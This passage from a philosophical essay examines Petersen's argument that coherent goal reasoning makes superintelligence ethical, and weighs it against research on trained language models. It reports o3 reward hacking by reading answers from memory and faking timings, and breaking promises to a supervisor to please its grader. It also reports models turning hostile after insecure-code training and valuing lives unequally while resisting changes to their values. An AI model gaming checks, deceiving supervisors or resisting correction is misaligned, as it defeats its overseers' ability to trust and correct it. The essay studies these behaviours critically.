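Step six is meant to supply that reason. Petersen argues that just as a coherent paperclip maximizer aims its successors at its own goals, it must see that its predecessors aimed it at theirs. Those predecessors include its human designers, who belong to the same thread even though they are made of flesh. The machine can guess why humans would want more paperclips and why they would not. If it interprets its goal as a recognizable continuation of theirs, it will try to make useful paperclips.

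Petersen admits that respecting the designers' goals may not be ethical. For example, a mad scientist might build the machine to turn everything and everyone into paperclips, as revenge on her first boss, at an office supply store. He replies that the scientist is also a successor on other threads. He argues that the machine will find no sharp line between her goals and those of other humans, so it will consider their goals too.

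The step from successors to predecessors treats a one-way relation as if it went both ways. An agent has an instrumental reason to pass on its goal, because what its successors do affects whether the goal is achieved. It has no such reason to adopt its makers' goal, since doing so would not help it achieve the goal it already has. Where the two goals differ, goal-content integrity would give it a reason not to change. A mother who wants her daughter to be a surgeon has a reason to raise her accordingly, but it does not follow that the daughter has a reason to want to be one. If the machine has no definite goal yet, goal-content integrity gives it no reason to reject the makers' goal, but no reason to adopt it either.

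Humans are a product of something like this process. Petersen describes reproduction as the "distal" goal that evolution reached by rewarding us for eating, mating and so on. People who learn this do not usually conclude that they misunderstood their own goals and should have as many children as possible. Many use contraception while fully understanding what natural selection favored.

A defender of step six can reply that evolution, unlike a designer, has no intentions. Nobody meant us to reproduce, so there is no meaning for us to recover. But a designer who writes "maximize paperclips" means something by it, and asking what she meant is the natural way to interpret a vague instruction. This difference makes the designers' intentions much better evidence about the goal than evolutionary history would be.

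Still, evidence about what someone intended matters to an agent only if the agent is trying to do what that person intended. Suppose a couple has a son so that he can take over the family shop. He knows exactly why they had him, and he can still coherently become a musician. If engineers build a machine whose goal refers to what they meant, as in Bostrom's sealed-envelope example, it will have a reason to find out what that was. But it will have that reason because of how the engineers built it, not just because it reasons coherently.

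Bostrom mentions two other ways a machine might take on human goals. The first is inheritance. A detailed copy of a human brain might keep the original person's motives, though the copying or later changes could corrupt them. This comes closest to what step six describes, but it applies only to machines copied from people. The second is social pressure. If others have preferences about an agent's goals, the agent may have reason to change its goals to satisfy or frustrate those preferences. Designers who could switch a machine off would give it such a reason for as long as they kept that power.

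### Counting everyone's goals

If the machine considers everyone's goals, it will find that many of them conflict. Petersen says it will handle these conflicts by coherence reasoning, as it already does with conflicts among its own considerations. In step seven, he claims that reasoning coherently over all creatures' goals to form one's own "plausibly just is ethical reasoning". He sees the same kind of impartial reasoning in the two main traditions of modern ethics, John Stuart Mill's utilitarianism and Kant's moral philosophy.

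He also compares it to three existing ideas. Coherent extrapolated volition is the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on the wishes humans would share if we knew more and thought more clearly. Ideal observer theories define the right act as the one that a fully informed and impartial observer would approve of. Reflective equilibrium is a method, associated with John Rawls, of adjusting general moral principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together.

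Each of these ideas includes something besides coherence. Yudkowsky starts from the wishes of humans, ideal observer theories stipulate impartiality, and Rawls starts from judgments that are already moral. The philosophy paper *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing* treats coherence as a matter of how a moral theory is built. A theory can be coherent in this sense and still fail to produce "even a single intuitively attractive moral evaluation", so the paper distinguishes this kind of coherence from reflective equilibrium. Petersen's machine would begin with many goals, only some of them moral, so it is not clear that its equilibrium would be the one Rawls was looking for.

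It would also have to decide how much each goal counts. Suppose two people want a park on a piece of land and a machine wants the metal underneath it. If all three wishes have equal weight, the park wins by 2 to 1. But if the machine then makes a thousand copies of itself that also want the metal, the metal wins by 1,001 to 2.

We might deny each copy its own vote because all the copies are one teleological thread. But if we sort purely by goals, the two people who want the park may also be one thread, and the result is a tie. We might instead count only beings that can suffer, or weigh each wish by how much fulfilling it would improve someone's life. These proposals are all reasonable, but they are rival ethical views. Each can be applied consistently, so the machine cannot use coherence to choose among them. The outcome depends on the weights, as it did in the calculation with five elements.

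Step five makes the difficulty worse, because Petersen argued there that copying leaves no sharp distinction between one morally valuable person and another. If so, there may be no fact about how many persons want the metal, yet a method that adds up everyone's goals needs some way to count them. An ethical theory could supply one, but Petersen hoped to derive ethics from the process without assuming a theory first.

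Petersen concludes only that the machine will be ethical "to the extent we think that" respecting such a wide array of goals is ethical reasoning. We might survive even if the machine isn't ideally ethical. Almost everything people want depends on their being alive, so any weighting that gave human goals a substantial share would forbid turning us all into paperclips. But a machine that already favored making paperclips, and knew that each copy of itself would count in the weighting, would have a reason to copy itself before weighing everyone's goals.

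## Whether learned goals turn out ethical: objections and trained AI systems

Petersen expects a machine to move toward ethics while it works out what its goal is. Other philosophers have gone further, claiming that a very intelligent machine could examine even a settled goal, judge it bad and give it up. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that Bostrom's warning uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. A machine that could escape human control would need general intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it. But the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given goal. People have general intelligence and can reconsider their goals. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether it was worth doing and stop, and Müller and Cannon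 see no reason why a superintelligence could not do the same.

### Being able to change a goal and wanting to

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström accepts that a superintelligence could reflect on its goal, but points out that it would need a standard for comparing that goal with others. A paperclip maximizer considering whether to protect ecosystems instead would judge both goals by how many paperclips they lead to, so it would nearly always keep its present goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the machine could not use some deeper measure of value. Häggström replied that such a machine would never have been a paperclip maximizer, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier to do. He later admits that this reply is somewhat circular,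 because it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) distinguishes skill at moral reasoning from the motive to act on it. A superintelligence might write excellent ethics papers and still care only about paperclips. Internalists hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong without some motive to avoid it. Dung thinks this would not protect us, because if a machine said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist would conclude only that the machine had not made a sincere moral judgment.

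Petersen can accept these replies, which hold for a machine that already has a settled goal. In his chapter, ethics enters earlier, while the machine is still forming its goal. If the machine doesn't yet know whether useless clips count as paperclips, it can't always work out which choice would produce more paperclips, so it lacks a complete standard for defending its goal.

Häggström gives a similar explanation for why people change their goals so readily. We lack a clear view of our final goals, if we have any, so we try out different ones until something suits us. He contrasts this with a single-minded AI, but Petersen's machine would be as unsure of its final goals as we are. That doesn't make it ethical. Häggström adds that this uncertainty makes people easy targets for outside attempts to influence their goals, and a machine with an unsettled goal might likewise be as open to bad influence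 as to good.

Häggström also describes a machine's goal as a point moving through a space of possible goals until it comes to rest. It could come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but in only one place if there is an objective morality that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover and obey. He suggests that there may instead be a limited number of resting places, so that where the goal ends depends on where it starts. Petersen's argument requires most complicated goals to start where they will drift toward an ethical resting place. In the calculation with five elements, a small change in one weight reversed the result, which suggests that a machine could settle on a hostile goal just as coherent as an ethical one.

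### Goals that come from training

Dung has a stronger argument, based on how engineers build AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a program receives a numerical reward for some results, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned it. Engineers can choose almost any reward, and the program can become very good at earning it. Some game-playing programs, for example, have learned to move in circles collecting points instead of playing as intended. Dung suggests that the reward determines the program's final goal, at least if having a goal just means behaving in a certain pattern.

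If he is right, a program acquires its goal and its skill together. This is a problem for Petersen, whose argument requires a program to become a good reasoner before its goal is settled. Training may fix the goal before the program can reason well about what that goal should be.

Dung has a reservation about his own argument because training a program to win a video game is much easier than training one to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks. He leaves open whether an arbitrary reward would work for the harder task. If only some rewards would, then a superintelligence's abilities would limit its goals. But these limits need not be ethical, since rewards for making money or passing difficult exams might also produce very broad abilities.

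Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that large language models, the programs behind chatbots, are an exception to the orthogonality thesis. These models learn by predicting huge quantities of human writing. Heylighen thinks they absorb human values along with human knowledge, and that they need these values to pick out what is relevant from an unmanageable number of possibilities. This supports the first steps of Petersen's argument, since a machine that learned from our writing would already know that people want paperclips to hold paper. But to predict what people write about kindness, a model needs to know how kind people behave, and it could know that without being kind.

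### Building a goal from simple parts

By 2020, Petersen was no longer relying on machines to become ethical on their own. In the paper where he called the chapter cold comfort, he proposed a way to design a machine that would learn good goals. He calls such machines "miktotelic", from the Greek for "blended goal". Engineers would give the machine many simple, easily programmed goals, and it would use coherence reasoning to combine them into a complicated one.

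Petersen uses a standard example from the philosophy of mind to explain why many simple goals might work better than one. A frog shoots out its tongue at a small dark object, which turns out to be a metal ball, and swallows it. It is hard to say whether the frog was after a fly, or food, or just any small dark thing that moves. If the frog also needed to sense warmth before it would snap, "any small dark thing" would no longer explain its behavior. Each further sense the frog uses, such as smell or hearing, leaves fewer possible explanations of what it is after.

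Petersen applies this to the goal of making people happy. A machine rewarded only for seeing smiles might fill space with tiny smiling faces, as Yudkowsky had warned. Petersen would also reward it for laughter, whistling, dancing, people's reports that they are happy, certain brain scans and the absence of coercion. The machine might then find that it could best balance these rewards by looking for one thing that lies behind most of them, happiness. Petersen says only that this "may be" the result. A drug that made everyone laugh, dance and report being happy would satisfy nearly every item on his list, so much would depend on how strongly the machine weighed the absence of coercion.

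Petersen shows how much weights matter with the story of Howard Raiffa, an expert on decision-making who had to choose between jobs at Columbia and Harvard. He invents scores for research, comfort and culture, giving Harvard 7, 8 and 4, and Columbia 5, 6 and 9. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, Harvard wins by 67 to 61. With weights of 3, 3 and 4, Columbia wins by 69 to 61. Petersen thinks Raiffa's choice was not arbitrary, because some combinations of research, comfort and culture really would have been better for him than others. If so, a machine's designers would have to find weights that lead it to the right combination.

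Petersen calls this the recipe problem. A cook can adjust a recipe after a bad meal, but Petersen writes that with a superintelligence the first trial "is likely to be our last". Designers would also have to decide which complicated goal they wanted. He suggests giving the machine simple reactions that match our judgments of right and wrong, such as an aversion to violence, and letting it work out principles that make sense of those reactions. It might conclude that some acts of violence are justified.

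This answers one objection to the chapter, because the machine would now start from moral judgments, as Rawls's method does. But it also gives up much of what made the chapter reassuring. In the chapter, almost any goal too complicated to program was supposed to lead a superintelligence toward ethics. In the later paper, Petersen says we do not want it to learn just any complex goal, and he relies on the designers to supply the right ingredients.

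### Whether models do what their makers meant

Researchers cannot yet test Petersen's argument on a superintelligence, but they can study what today's language models have learned to pursue. Such studies are a limited test because they show what training does to a model, and a mind that reasoned far better about its own goals might reach different conclusions. Good behavior would also not prove that an AI's goals are ethical, given Bostrom's warning that an unfriendly AI would behave well until its release.

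The evidence bears most directly on step six, which says that a machine will respect what its makers intended. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that in one test it asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program. METR's software timed the program and compared its output with a correct answer. The program o3 wrote found the correct answer in the testing software's memory, returned it, and interfered with the timing so that the program seemed to take almost no time. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time.

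Instructions made little difference. METR ran a similar task 20 times with each of several prompts and counted how often o3 began by planning to cheat. A table that Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces gives the results:

| Added instruction | Share of runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
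| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The differences between these figures mean little because each prompt was run only 20 times. METR chose a task on which o3 often cheated, and across one large set of tasks it found cheating in only 0.7% of runs. METR also acknowledges that models may treat such tests as a game where finding loopholes is part of the challenge. Even so, o3's behavior shows that a model can recognize what a user wants and then do something else. A better understanding of people would not have changed o3's behavior in these cases.

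If better reasoning brought models closer to their makers' intentions, more capable models should cheat less. In 2026, Rogero, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found mixed results. More capable models cheated less on one benchmark, but in two other studies they cheated more in most of the model families compared.

METR's tests did not show what o3 was pursuing when it cheated. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI investigated this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) by changing what the model believed. They took versions of o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty and that the grader, the automatic process that scores a model's work, rewarded finishing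 the task by any means. The other copy learned the reverse.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, even though it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise, in about 300 runs per copy.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
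| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Late in training, the model mostly did what it believed the grader rewarded, even when it believed its makers wanted the opposite. The researchers found a similar pattern in a test that tempted the model to falsify reports. They also tested harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader, while its choices between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, changed much less.

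A defender of Petersen could point out that these were unfinished versions of o3, and that companies normally add safety training before they release a model. But if a model respects its makers' wishes only after training that rewards it for doing so, then coherent reasoning alone doesn't explain that respect. The makers also built the grader, so following it might seem like a way of carrying out their intentions. Højmark and colleagues tried to rule out this reading by training the model on documents in which OpenAI's leaders wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

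### How good and bad behavior spread

In step three, Petersen supposes that changing one part of a machine's goals will lead to changes in other parts until they all fit together. Something that looks like this happens in language models, but it can make them worse. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code and no explanation or warning. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, advising one user to hire a hitman and saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. In the newer GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about 50%.

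The researchers also trained a model on the same insecure code, but with the user asking for it, for example to teach a class about security. This model did not turn hostile in the same way. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that models generalize from the intention the examples seem to imply. Secretly giving someone dangerous code fits with being malicious, and so does recommending a hitman. If this is right, the first model became more consistent by extending its new bad behavior to other areas.

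Training a model to behave well in one area can also improve its behavior in others. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) describes an experiment with a model that had learned to be helpful but had received no safety training. After the researchers trained it to respond well to requests involving harassment or illegal acts, it behaved better across a range of other safety categories, including some removed from the training data. They repeated this with four sets of written principles. Three came from rival ethical theories, and the fourth was an instruction to serve the good of humanity. All four produced a broad improvement.

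This is some of the best evidence for Petersen's argument from research on trained models. It suggests that a small amount of ethical training can have broad effects, and that people may not need to agree on an ethical theory before training begins. But the researchers supplied the ethics, as Petersen's 2020 design would require. Together with the insecure-code experiment, this result suggests that what spreads through a model depends on what its trainers put in.

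Researchers disagree about whether this spreading has anything to do with coherence. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* reviews a study that found a "toxic persona" inside a model, a pattern of activity that grew stronger with training on insecure code and then appeared on unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) disputes explanations of this kind. In its experiments, models gave worse answers to questions that more closely resembled the training data, as measured inside the model before the harmful training. The average correlation between distance from the training data and bad behavior was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. On this account, the model extends a habit to similar situations rather than adjusting its goals to fit one another. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the question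 remains open, partly because researchers have tested the rival explanations on different models and data.

### Whether preferences become more coherent

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured coherence more directly. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them. One sign of incoherence is a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. If a model's preferences were random, about a quarter of sets of three outcomes would form a cycle. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. Larger models also had more definite preferences, and a single numerical ranking predicted their choices more accurately.

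So preferences do seem to become more coherent as models grow, as Petersen would expect, but some of them were far from ethical. The researchers calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. This illustrates the difficulty with step seven, since a ranking can be free of cycles and still give some people very little weight.

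Petersen could reply that avoiding cycles is only a small part of coherence. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked outright. Its principles and its choices therefore conflict. A better coherence reasoner would have to resolve the conflict, either by bringing its choices into line with its principles or by deciding that lives are not equally valuable. The experiment doesn't show which it would do.

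Two further results seem to support Petersen's argument. Larger models had more similar preferences and were generally more averse to gaining power by force. But the researchers suspect that the models agree because they learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is weak evidence that good reasoning leads to those values.

Larger models were also more opposed to future changes in their own values, especially when a change would reverse a strong preference. This resembles the goal-content integrity behind step four. All these results come mainly from models' answers to questions, and the researchers say the results do not show that models actively resist such changes. If models did resist them, it would be a problem for Petersen's hopes, because a model could start protecting its values while it still thought some people's lives were worth a tenth of others'.
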